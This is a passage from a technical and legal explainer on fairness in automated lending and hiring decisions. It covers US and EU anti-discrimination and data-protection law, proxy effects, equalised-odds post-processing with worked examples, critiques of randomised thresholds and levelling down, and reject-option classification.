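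Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws, notably New Jersey's, are unaffected, according to *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The federal change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and other lending that isn't tied to housing. A national lender still has good reason to test its models for gaps between groups.

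US public bodies must also satisfy strict scrutiny when they use race in a decision, which means showing that its use is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. If a court used different risk thresholds for black and white defendants, that policy would have to pass this test.

### The European Union

European law has separate rules on whether an organisation may process sensitive data and whether it may treat people differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but it covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the firms that develop them or market them under their own name.

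In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deleted that provision and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. Processing must be strictly necessary, and an organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
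- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data were not enough.

Article 4a now also covers organisations that use an AI system (deployers) and providers of systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys its scores from another firm can therefore rely on it, though the extension creates no duty to look for bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for the exception to have a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards in their joint opinion of January 2026.

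The duties on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers may already process sensitive data to prepare for these duties.

Article 4a clearly allows testing, and it can support the choice of a fairer model. It is less suited to group-specific thresholds. These are a form of bias correction, but the bank would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used them. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected. The bank would also have to show that no rule without these data could correct the bias.

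Even if the bank may process the data, equal-treatment law may forbid using them to set different thresholds for different groups. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment and services offered to the public, prohibits direct discrimination: treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. A higher threshold for one ethnic group appears to fit this definition. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, is lawful if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination has no such general defence. The directive lets member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages, so a bank would probably need support in national law to rely on this exception. Similar limits apply to sex. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption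 that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics.

### Using group membership through proxies

One apparent way round these restrictions is to use group data in training to try to equalise approval rates, but not to give the finished model group as an input. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call such methods disparate learning processes. They argue that these models still treat people differently by group, and do it less efficiently than openly setting a different threshold for each group.

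If the other inputs fully reveal a person's group, a flexible enough model can infer it and in effect apply separate thresholds. If they only partly reveal it, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring data where only work experience matters. Women average 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tend to have longer hair. The trained model nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the employer would previously have turned down.

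The same pattern appeared in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, with artificial bias added by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The model's input data contained only weak clues to gender, such as country and field of interest. The model still changed 43 predicted admissions in the test data to rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics looked typical of men.

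The argument that open thresholds are more efficient starts by fixing the share of each group that the bank will approve. The most accurate choice is then to approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, which amounts to one threshold per group. Any other rule with the same shares must pass over someone in favour of a member of the same group who is less likely to repay, so it can't be more accurate.

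Lipton and colleagues compared the two approaches on five public datasets. They set the group thresholds so that accuracy matched that of the model trained without group membership as an input. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means equal rates.

| Dataset | No adjustment | Group used only in training | Group thresholds |
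|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31 | 29 | 52.9 |
| Marketing | 82 | 102 | 100.3 |
| Credit default | 88 | 85 | 100.0 |
| Staff turnover | 65 | 69 | 100.4 |
| Customer turnover | 49 | 84 | 100.2 |

Group thresholds came closer to equal rates in every dataset. However, the experiments tested only one training method, which relies on approximations. The proof is more general, but it assumes the decision-maker knows everyone's true probability, and it covers gaps in approval rates rather than equal opportunity.

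Proxies can also create bad incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) returns to the admissions example and notes that such a model favours applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants, including women, in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. Over time this could reinforce the segregation that helped cause the gap.

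Lipton and colleagues see further advantages in open thresholds, which preserve the ranking within each group, can be set so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses, and are easier for policymakers to understand. Their paper leaves open whether such thresholds are legal. The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, thinks the law should not permit either approach when the aim is racial balance. Both sides agree that removing group membership from a model's inputs doesn't make the model neutral. Lipton and colleagues treat this as a reason to use group membership openly, while the Office objects to the racial purpose itself. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, offer a third position, a form of bias-aware hiring that they consider compatible with *Ricci*.

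The Office's objection is strongest when an employer works backwards from a target racial mix. It is weaker when a score underestimates one group's performance and the employer corrects the error. The correction takes race into account, but its purpose is accuracy, and the employer would have the same reason to make it whichever group benefited.

### Wrong or missing group labels

Many organisations don't know which groups the people they assess belong to. Regulation B limits the protected information that US lenders may collect, with separate provisions for self-testing and required monitoring. Some employers may also stop recording such information if they no longer have to report it. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending a yearly report on the sex, race and ethnicity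 of workers at larger companies. These reports contain only totals for ten broad job categories, so they could not themselves be used to set thresholds.

A bank without group labels can guess them, for instance from surnames. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the effect of using such guesses in the equalised-odds method of Hardt and colleagues. The paper assumes that some group labels are wrong in the data used to compute the adjustment, but that the true group is known when the rule is applied. This could describe an employer that sets its rule with purchased data and then asks applicants for their group, but not a lender that is unable or not allowed to know an applicant's group.

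They prove that the adjustment cannot widen either gap, in true positive rates or in false positive rates, if two conditions hold:

1. Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, mistakes in the group label are unrelated to the model's original prediction.
2. For each outcome, the share of group 1 with a wrong label and the share of group 2 with a wrong label add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

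The second condition is mild. If both groups have the same error rate, labels that are wrong 49% of the time still satisfy it. But the adjustment helps less as labels get worse, because wrong labels mix the groups together and make the original model look fairer than it is.

In the lending example, the true positive rates at the common threshold are 80% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. Suppose the bank's records misstate the group of 20% of people in each group, regardless of outcome or decision. The measured rates are then about 76% and 58%. To close this measured gap, the bank decides to approve 42% of group 2's refused applicants at random. When it applies this rule using people's true groups, group 2's rate rises to 71%. This reduces the true gap from 30 points to 9, whereas with correct labels the bank could have removed it.

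The first condition is easier to break. Suppose the records list 15 of the 20 creditworthy people refused in group 2 as members of group 1, and every other label is correct. Group 2 then appears to have a true positive rate of 80%, against 64% for group 1. A bank that trusts these figures will approve 44% of group 1's refused applicants. This raises group 1's actual true positive rate to 89% and widens the real gap from 30 percentage points to 39, even though the labels easily meet the second condition.

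Awasthi and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail even if the first condition is violated moderately or the second minimally. In one experiment with census data, they changed the group labels only of people whom the model had misclassified, and the gaps grew sharply even at moderate error rates. They suggest that guessing race from surnames while predicting creditworthiness from income would plausibly satisfy the first condition. Guesses based on home address are riskier if the credit score also reflects where people live.

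Awasthi and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the adjustment with real guesses of group membership. They predicted whether 1,885 people had used various drugs in the past decade, and guessed each person's gender from two personality traits. 40% of the guesses were wrong. For amphetamines, the adjustment reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the false positive gap grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample. The adjustment also reduced accuracy less than one based on the true labels, mainly because it was a smaller adjustment. For amphetamines, the overall error rate rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, compared with 35.2% using the true labels.

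### Rules that need no group label

A bank that doesn't know an applicant's group must treat everyone with the same score alike, unless it uses other information about them. In the lending example, it could equalise the true positive rates by approving everyone who scores 0.6 and a randomly chosen quarter of those who score 0.8. This would make both rates 35%, but the bank would reject most of its safest applicants. If a higher score must never reduce an applicant's chance of approval, the bank can equalise the rates only by giving everyone the same chance, whatever their score.

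Some newer methods therefore go back to the model and use more than its original score. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run the model twice for each person, once with the group set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and average the two scores:

f̂(x) = ½ × (f(x, 0) + f(x, 1))

Here x stands for the person's other characteristics. The method can be applied without knowing the person's real group, and two people with the same x always get the same score. In tests on three datasets with three types of model, the method reduced the gap in positive decisions by up to 38% and the average gap in true and false positive rates by up to 45%. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

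The method can't control how large a gap remains, because averaging removes only the direct influence of the group input. Arévalo and Oliva prove that it achieves demographic parity under certain assumptions, but the best reduction in their tests was 38%, so those assumptions did not hold there. Income, address and other characteristics can still carry information about group membership, and the groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome. The method also requires a model that takes group as an input, which a US lender would have good legal reason to avoid. If the bank's model doesn't use group membership, both runs produce the same score and the 30-point gap in true positive rates does not change.

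## Computing an equalised-odds rule

A bank that is allowed to use group membership can compute an equalised-odds rule from past cases for which it knows each person's group, outcome and model output. The rule must bring every group to the same operating point, and the bank chooses the shared point with the lowest total cost of errors. Hardt and colleagues solve this first for models that output only yes or no, and then for models that output a score.

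### Starting from yes-or-no predictions

Suppose a lender's software outputs only a yes or a no, and each applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1. (These groups are unrelated to groups 1 and 2 in the earlier lending example.) A derived predictor can use only an applicant's group and the software's prediction. There are therefore four kinds of applicant, and four probabilities describe the rule. In each group, let p be the chance that an applicant with a predicted yes gets a loan, and q the chance that an applicant with a predicted no gets one. Setting p to 1 and q to 0 keeps the software's decisions.

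Of the people in a group who would default, the software approves a share equal to its FPR and refuses the rest. The new rule approves a fraction p of the first set and a fraction q of the second. The same reasoning applies to the people who would repay, so

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

As p and q vary between 0 and 1, the new operating point ranges over a parallelogram on the ROC plot. Its corners are (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone; (1, 1), where it approves everyone; the software's own operating point; and the point produced by reversing every prediction. Hardt and colleagues prove that derived predictors can reach every point in this region and none outside it. Sensible rules lie on the two upper edges. The lender refuses some predicted yeses at random on the edge from (0, 0) to the software's point, and approves some predicted noes at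 random on the edge from the software's point to (1, 1).

An equalised-odds rule needs a point that lies in both groups' parallelograms. If the software predicts no better than chance in one group, that group's parallelogram collapses onto the diagonal, and the lender can do no better than decide at random for everyone in both groups. Otherwise the parallelograms overlap above the diagonal, and the lender looks for the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss.

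This search is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the four probabilities. Each must lie between 0 and 1, and the new FPR and TPR must be the same in both groups. The quantity to minimise is the expected cost per applicant:

(cost of a false positive) × (share who default) × FPR + (cost of a false negative) × (share who repay) × (1 − TPR)

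### A worked example

Group 0 has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.70, and group 1 has an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.80. Half of each group repays, and the two kinds of error cost the same. The constraints on the rates are

0.1p₀ + 0.9q₀ = 0.3p₁ + 0.7q₁ (equal FPR)

0.7p₀ + 0.3q₀ = 0.8p₁ + 0.2q₁ (equal TPR)

Neither group can reach the other's operating point. At an FPR of 0.30, group 0's TPR can be at most 0.767, and at an FPR of 0.10, group 1's can be at most 0.267. The best shared point is where the upper edges of the two parallelograms cross. Group 0's edge runs from (0.10, 0.70) to (1, 1), so its TPR is 2/3 + FPR/3. Group 1's edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.30, 0.80), so its TPR is 8/3 × FPR. The edges cross at an FPR of 2/7 (about 0.286) and a TPR of 16/21 (about 0.762).

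| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (FPR, TPR) | (0.10, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.80) |
| Chance of a loan after a predicted yes | 100% | 95.2% |
| Chance of a loan after a predicted no | 20.6% | 0% |
| New (FPR, TPR) | (0.286, 0.762) | (0.286, 0.762) |
| Error rate before | 20% | 25% |
| Error rate after | 26.2% | 26.2% |

The lender randomly accepts 20.6% of the group 0 applicants the software rejected and randomly refuses 4.8% of the group 1 applicants the software approved. With 1,000 people in each group, the lender gives loans to about 124 more people in group 0, of whom 31 repay and 93 default. It turns away about 26 more people in group 1, 19 of whom would have repaid, so both changes produce more mistakes than they correct.

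A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. With four unknown probabilities and two equations, at least two of the probabilities at a corner are exactly 0 or 1. A rule for two groups therefore never needs to randomise decisions in more than two of the four cases.

The crossing point remains the best choice if a false positive costs between one third and 2.67 times as much as a false negative. If it costs less than that, the lender should approve everyone, and if it costs more, the lender should approve no one.

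IBM's equalised-odds program, in the version online in May 2024, doesn't take these costs into account. It minimises FPR minus TPR, summed over the two groups, so base rates and group sizes don't enter the calculation either. The program gives the right answer in the worked example, where the base rates are one half and the costs are equal. But it would give the same answer if a false positive cost four times as much as a false negative, and the lender would then lose money on both groups.

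IBM's program also rounds down when it applies the rule. It multiplies the number of people in a batch by the probability of a flip, drops the fraction, and flips that many labels at random. With a probability of 20.6%, a batch that contains four or fewer rejected applicants from group 0 produces no flips. A lender that ran the program on one application at a time would make the same decisions as it would without the rule.

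### Starting from scores

With a score, the lender can choose any point on each group's ROC curve by setting a threshold for that group. Separate thresholds alone are enough for equalised odds if the groups' curves meet at a useful point. If the curves coincide, the lender can choose any point on them and use the threshold that produces it in each group, even though the two thresholds differ.

The groups' ROC curves usually differ, and they may meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1) or at a point with a high expected loss. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that a deterministic rule can satisfy equalised odds only under quite restrictive conditions, whereas a randomised rule can do so under mild assumptions. Small samples can also prevent the rates from matching. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, point out that if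 one group has two people with the positive outcome and the other has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so without randomisation the rates can match only at 0 or 1.

Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a randomised threshold. If the lender picks one of two thresholds at random for each applicant, the expected operating point lies on the straight line between the points for the two thresholds, at a position set by the probability of picking each. The points a group can reach in this way form the convex hull of its ROC curve. The upper edge of the hull follows the curve where the curve bulges outwards and runs straight across any dents. A dent occurs where the score ranks people badly, and choosing at random between the thresholds on either side of it makes fewer errors than using any single threshold inside it.

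The lender can give all groups the same FPR and TPR at any point that lies in every group's hull. At each FPR, the highest TPR that all groups can reach is the lowest of their individual maximums. These values form, in effect, the ROC curve of the best equalised-odds rules, and the lender chooses the point on it with the lowest cost.

In the earlier lending example, the hulls of groups 1 and 2 cross at an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 53.3%. Group 1's hull is lower to the left of this point, and group 2's is lower to the right. Suppose the bank earns $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a default. Half of the 200 applicants are good borrowers and half are bad, so moving right along the shared curve raises profit only while the TPR rises more than 2.33 times as fast as the FPR. The TPR rises 2.67 times as fast before the crossing and at the same rate as the FPR just after it, so the crossing is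 the most profitable point.

The bank reaches this point in group 1 with a lottery between approving nobody and using a threshold of 0.7. On average, it approves 40 of the 45 people who score 0.8 and refuses five, who each have an 80% chance of repaying. In group 2, it uses a lottery between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. It approves everyone who scores 0.6 or more and, on average, one in nine of the 30 people who score 0.4, so it lends to about three people with a 40% chance of repaying. The expected profit is $2,000, compared with $2,750 when the bank equalises only the true positive rates and $5,500 when it equalises nothing.

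Equal opportunity needs no lottery if the ROC curves are continuous. It only requires the groups to have the same TPR, and a continuous curve passes through every TPR from 0 to 1, so each group has a single threshold that produces whatever TPR the bank chooses. The total cost has only one low point as the common TPR varies, so a computer can find it by ternary search, which compares the cost at two trial values, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

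The rule may still need a lottery when scores take only a few values, as in the earlier demographic-parity example, but the lottery affects few people when there are many different scores. In Fairlearn's hospital example, the rule for men uses thresholds of about 0.099 and 0.104, and a man whose score falls between them has a 0.2% chance of a positive prediction.

### How good the result is

A derived predictor uses only an applicant's score and group. The ideal score, called the Bayes optimal regressor, is the true probability that the applicant will repay, given all the available information, including group membership. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with this score, the best derived equalised-odds rule has no higher expected loss than the best equalised-odds rule of any kind. The result also covers equal opportunity and every other criterion that depends only on the joint distribution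 of decisions, groups and outcomes.

The proof starts with any fair rule, however complicated, and constructs a derived predictor with the same error rates. When an applicant from group 2 with a score of 0.6 arrives, the new rule draws a random set of data from the distribution among people in group 2 who score 0.6, and applies the original rule to that instead of the applicant's own data. The decision depends only on score, group and chance. Because the score is the exact probability of repayment, the applicant's other data contain no further information about the outcome. Replacing them with someone else's therefore leaves each group's true and false positive rates, and hence the cost, unchanged.

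*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) extends earlier results to a broader setting. It shows that the best fair rule there still uses one threshold per group on the ideal score, possibly with a lottery for people exactly at the threshold.

No lender has the ideal score, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an imperfect one. Let d measure how far the actual score is from the ideal. For each group, outcome and threshold, it compares the share of people above the threshold under the two scores, and d is the largest difference. The best equalised-odds rule derived from the actual score then satisfies

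expected cost ≤ (expected cost of the best possible equalised-odds rule) + 2√2 × d

where a single error costs at most 1. If d is 0.05 and both errors cost 1, the derived rule could make up to 14 percentage points more errors than the best fair rule, so the guarantee is loose. The lender can't calculate d anyway, because that would require the ideal score. A large d also doesn't prove that the rule is bad. Halving every score would change d a great deal but leave the ROC curves, and hence the available rules, exactly as they were.

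Both results assume that the lender knows the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes exactly. In practice it estimates the ROC curves from a sample, which adds further error. The ideal score also uses group membership as an input, which the laws described earlier may not allow.

### When post-processing does badly

Woodworth and colleagues construct cases in which an accurate and fair rule exists but post-processing can't produce it. In one version of their first example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and one other feature, say a record of paying rent on time, matches it for 90%. The errors of the two are independent. The most accurate yes-or-no predictions follow group membership alone, so the software approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Because these predictions contain no information beyond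 the group, post-processing can equalise the odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which makes half of the decisions wrong. A rule based on the rent record would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 10%.

The problem disappears if the software outputs probabilities. In the group that mostly repays, applicants with a good rent record have a 99% chance of repaying and those without one have a 68% chance. In the other group, the figures are 32% and 0.6%. A threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second therefore separates applicants with good records from those without, and the lender gets the 10% error rate. The example is a strong reason to keep a model's scores instead of only its decisions.

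Scores do not help in the second example, where the model may use only a few inputs. If it may use only one, the most accurate model uses group membership, and its score again contains no other information. Correcting it gives a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25. With the same percentages as before, the best fair model under the same input limit has a squared error of at most 0.09. A lender that insists on a very simple scorecard could face a mild form of this problem.

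Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be imposed during training. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no rule during training is computationally intractable in general. They recommend, on statistical grounds, splitting the data in two, training an approximately fair model on the first half, and post-processing it on the second. Tang and Zhang reach a compatible result, proving that post-processing can do no better than training on all the features with the fairness constraint when both use the same loss function. In both of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, group membership predicts the outcome better than any other input, so the examples are poor evidence of how often post-processing fails on real data.

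### How Fairlearn searches for the rule

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer implements this method by building each group's hull from the possible thresholds and then searching the grid of target values mentioned earlier. At each value it averages the groups' results, weighted by group size, and it picks the value with the best average. For equalised odds, the grid consists of false positive rates, according to Fairlearn's reference page. At each rate the program takes the lowest true positive rate among the groups' hulls, since every group can reach it.

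If a group's hull lies above the chosen point, the group's TPR must be lowered to match that point's. Fairlearn does this by replacing the model's predictions for a random share of the group with random ones. Each random prediction is positive with probability equal to the common FPR, so the replacement lowers the group's TPR without changing its FPR.

The user guide applies equalised odds by race to the hospital readmission data, with a common FPR of 51.1%. The program ignores the model for 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African-American patients and 7.1% of white patients. The model's ROC curve is highest for Asian patients, so the group with the best predictions loses the most information. An Asian patient with the highest possible score has only a 78% chance of a positive prediction, and one with the lowest has a 23% chance. Fairlearn warns that giving people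 a fixed chance of a positive prediction, regardless of their data, is unacceptable in some applications.

For equalised odds, ThresholdOptimizer can maximise only accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of negatives correctly refused, so a bank can't enter a loss of $700 and a gain of $300. Since version 0.13.0, users can allow a small gap between groups when equalising a single rate, but not for equalised odds. Versions before 0.10 used a classifier's yes-or-no predictions by default, even if the model could supply probabilities, so older code may lose the advantage of scores without its owner knowing. ThresholdOptimizer retrains the model unless the user states that it is already trained.

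The open-source package error_parity is more flexible because it lets users choose how heavily to weight each kind of error and how large a gap to tolerate between the groups' operating points. Its *Core concepts* page explains that it too can lower a group's operating point, by combining at most two thresholds with a random prediction where necessary.

### Choosing the operating points first

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* separates the choice of operating points from the choice of a rule that produces them. The method first calculates each group's hull. It then looks for target points, one per group, that together minimise the loss from errors while keeping the groups within a set tolerance on several criteria. The points don't have to coincide, so the method can handle requirements such as predictive parity.

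Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates are all weighted sums of the rates, so they fit into a linear program. Predictive parity compares the share of approved people who have the positive outcome, and this is a ratio:

base rate × TPR / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

The method fixes a value that the ratio must be close to in every group, which makes the constraint linear. It solves the resulting linear program for each value on a grid and keeps the best solution.

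In the second step, the method picks a point on the edge of each group's hull and mixes the rule for that point with a random draw until it reaches the target FPR and TPR. Many such combinations give the same rates, so the method selects the one with the fewest expected overrides. Hardt and colleagues treated random flips and the threshold search separately, and combining them makes more operating points available when the scores are coarse.

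The paper tests the method on the COMPAS data and on US census income data, with a tolerance of five percentage points on four criteria. On COMPAS, the gap in true positive rates fell from 27 to 3 points and the gap in false positive rates from 19 to 5, while accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. On the income data, with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. These losses were close to the minimum, since a version with access to the test data reached only 62% on COMPAS and 69% on the income data. Random draws overrode about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income data, excluding decisions changed by the new thresholds.

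Much of the loss of accuracy comes from enforcing predictive parity. A competing method that aimed only at equalised odds kept accuracy at 67% and 78% on the two datasets, but left predictive-parity gaps of 14 and 33 points. The new method reduced those gaps to 7 points on both datasets, but it widened another gap that it did not constrain. On the income data, the share of refused people who in fact had the positive outcome differed between groups by 8 points before the adjustment and by 23 afterwards.

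### The objection to lotteries

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object to the effect of randomised thresholds on individuals. They applied the method of Hardt and colleagues to the 2003 credit data, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. White applicants who scored between 25 and about 50 all had a 50% chance of a loan, although a person at 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default as a person at 49.5. Someone who scored 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as someone at 25. Raising one's score therefore affects the chance of a loan only at the ends of the range, where the effect is very large.

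A further complaint is that the possible chances of approval differ between groups. In the same example, some black applicants had a 97.2% chance of a loan, which no white applicant could have, and no black applicant could have the 50% chance. Small and colleagues propose a criterion of "individual odds", which requires any chance of approval available at some score in one group to be available at some score in every other group.

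Their alternative keeps the lottery but makes the chance of approval rise smoothly from 0% at the lower threshold to 100% at the upper one. If the fixed lottery gave a 50% chance, the simplest replacement is a straight line between the two thresholds. They also try quadratic, cubic and fourth-order curves. The steepest part of the curve limits how much a small change in score can alter a person's chances. Depending on the curve, a white applicant who scores 49.5 is 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one who scores 25.

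In the credit data and in COMPAS, the smooth curves changed each group's accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. This is expected, because a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate and operating point, and both kinds of lottery are designed to reach the same operating point. Small and colleagues improve how the rule distributes errors among people, without reducing the number of errors.

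The improvement has a drawback if higher scores really do mean better borrowers. A smooth curve inside the old band would then approve better applicants than the fixed lottery did, putting the group above the shared operating point. To bring the group back down, the lender has to extend the lottery to some scores that the fixed version decided outright. The applicant who scores 25, for instance, is no longer at the bottom of the band. Two people with identical scores in the same group can also still get different answers. The proposal fails its own criterion when applied to all four racial groups, because Hispanic applicants, who have the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, face a single threshold and so never have a chance between 0% and 100%.

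Lotteries also cause a practical problem if people can reapply. In the worked example, a rejected applicant in group 0 has a 20.6% chance of approval. If the lender makes a new draw each time, someone who applies three times has a 50% chance, and the groups' rates become unequal again. The lender can prevent this by recording the first draw and reusing it.

Equal opportunity avoids most of these problems when scores take many values, since it needs almost no randomisation. This helps where applicants have a right to an explanation, because a rejection decided at random is hard to defend.

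### Levelling down

A more basic objection is that the method achieves equality by making decisions worse. Fairlearn's guide uses the philosophers' term "levelling down" for cases where one group loses and no other group gains. In its hospital example, predictions for Asian patients become less accurate, and nobody else's predictions improve as a result.

Whether a rule levels down depends partly on what counts as a benefit. In the worked example, both groups do worse when measured by error rate, which rises in each. But the share of creditworthy people who get a loan rises from 70% to 76.2% in group 0 and falls from 80% to 76.2% in group 1. By that measure, the rule doesn't level down, because group 0 gains what counts as a benefit while group 1 loses some of it.

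Equal opportunity can be harsher in this respect. Suppose the two groups in the worked example are the same size and the lender equalises only the true positive rates. The lender loses least by leaving group 0 as it is and refusing, at random, one in eight of the group 1 applicants it would have approved. The approval rate for creditworthy applicants in group 1 then falls from 80% to 70%, the same as in group 0, and no one in group 0 gains a loan.

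Higher error costs can make the result even more extreme. If a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, a lender with no fairness requirement will lend to the 40% of group 0 with a predicted yes and to nobody in group 1. Under equalised odds, every shared operating point that grants any loans loses money, so the best rule is to lend to no one. The requirement therefore denies loans to 350 creditworthy borrowers per thousand in group 0 without helping anyone in group 1.

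Hardt and colleagues reply with the argument described earlier, that the loss gives the lender a reason to collect better data. Suppose that, in the worked example, group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, and better data could make the lender's predictions as good for group 1 as for group 0. Without a fairness requirement, this would reduce the overall error rate from 20.5% to 20%, which may not be worth the expense. Under equalised odds, it would reduce the rate from 26.2% to 20%, because the lender could also stop making deliberate mistakes about group 0, the other nine tenths of applicants. Small and colleagues make a similar argument, adding that a model's owner can invest in better data, while the people the model assesses cannot.

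The incentive is real, but in the meantime the rule harms borrowers as well as the lender. Some good borrowers in group 1 are randomly denied loans, and some borrowers in group 0 take on debts that they will fail to repay. The argument is also weaker when the lender can respond by withdrawing from the market, as when it lends to no one. It is most convincing when the lender neglected a small group and could fix this fairly quickly.

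Allowing a small gap between the groups' rates reduces the loss of accuracy. If the lender in the worked example accepts a difference of up to five percentage points in each rate, it can leave group 1's decisions unchanged and approve one in six of group 0's rejected applicants. Group 0 then has an FPR of 25% and a TPR of 75%, against 30% and 80% in group 1, and the error rate is 25% in both groups instead of 26.2%.

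## Running reject-option classification

Reject-option classification overrides the model only in a critical region around the threshold, and it needs no randomisation. In that region, the group that Kamiran, Karim and Zhang call "deprived" gets a yes, and the group they call "favoured" gets a no. They justified the method in 2012 with the hypothesis that biased decisions cluster near the decision boundary.

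### Why bias might cluster near the threshold

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, describe a simple model of such bias. A decision-maker first scores each applicant on merit, then adds a fixed amount for members of the favoured group and subtracts the same amount for members of the deprived group. The decision is based on the adjusted score.

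Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1. A woman with a merit score of 0.55 drops to 0.45 and gets a no, while a woman with 0.75 drops to 0.65 and still gets a yes. A man with 0.45 rises to 0.55 and gets a yes instead of a no. The bias therefore changes the outcome only for women with merit scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and men with merit scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

A model trained on these decisions can learn the bias through proxies for group membership. If its scores match the biased scores, the wrongly rejected women have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and the wrongly accepted men have scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Reversing the decisions for both groups gives the same decisions as merit alone would have produced.

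### The rule and the costs it implies

A parameter θ, between 0.5 and 1, sets the width of the critical region. If p is a person's score, the region contains everyone with 1 − θ ≤ p ≤ θ. The rule is then:

1. Outside the region, a person gets a yes if p is above 0.5 and a no otherwise.
2. Inside the region, a member of the deprived group gets a yes.
3. Inside the region, a member of the favoured group gets a no.

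With θ at 0.6, a woman receives a positive decision if her score is at least 0.4, and a man only if his is above 0.6. The procedure is equivalent to setting two group thresholds, 1 − θ for the deprived group and θ for the favoured group.

These thresholds imply different error costs for the two groups. Suppose that in the deprived group a false negative (b) costs θ/(1 − θ) times as much as a false positive (a). The earlier formula for the best threshold, a / (a + b), then gives

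1 / (1 + θ/(1 − θ)) = 1 − θ

Swapping the two costs gives θ, the threshold for the favoured group. At θ = 0.6, the ratio between the costs is 1.5. In a loan decision where men are the favoured group, refusing a creditworthy woman would count as 1.5 times as bad as lending to a woman who defaults, while lending to a man who defaults would count as 1.5 times as bad as refusing a creditworthy man. At θ = 0.9, the ratio is 9. Anyone who would not defend a ninefold difference should hesitate to use that setting just because it closes the gap.

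Another argument for the method, which doesn't depend on the bias hypothesis, is that reversing borderline decisions adds the fewest expected errors. With a calibrated score, a yes at 0.55 is right 55% of the time and a no would be right 45% of the time, so changing the yes to a no adds 0.1 expected errors. Changing a yes at 0.80 adds 0.6.

The symmetry of the region is harder to justify. If scores are calibrated and take many values, and both kinds of error are equally serious, the most accurate way to reach demographic parity is to move each group's threshold in inverse proportion to the group's size, because a one-point change in a small group's approval rate affects few people and so causes few errors. If women are a tenth of applicants, their threshold should fall by nine points for every point that the men's threshold rises. Equal shifts are the most accurate only when the groups are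 the same size.

### Everyone still gets an automatic decision

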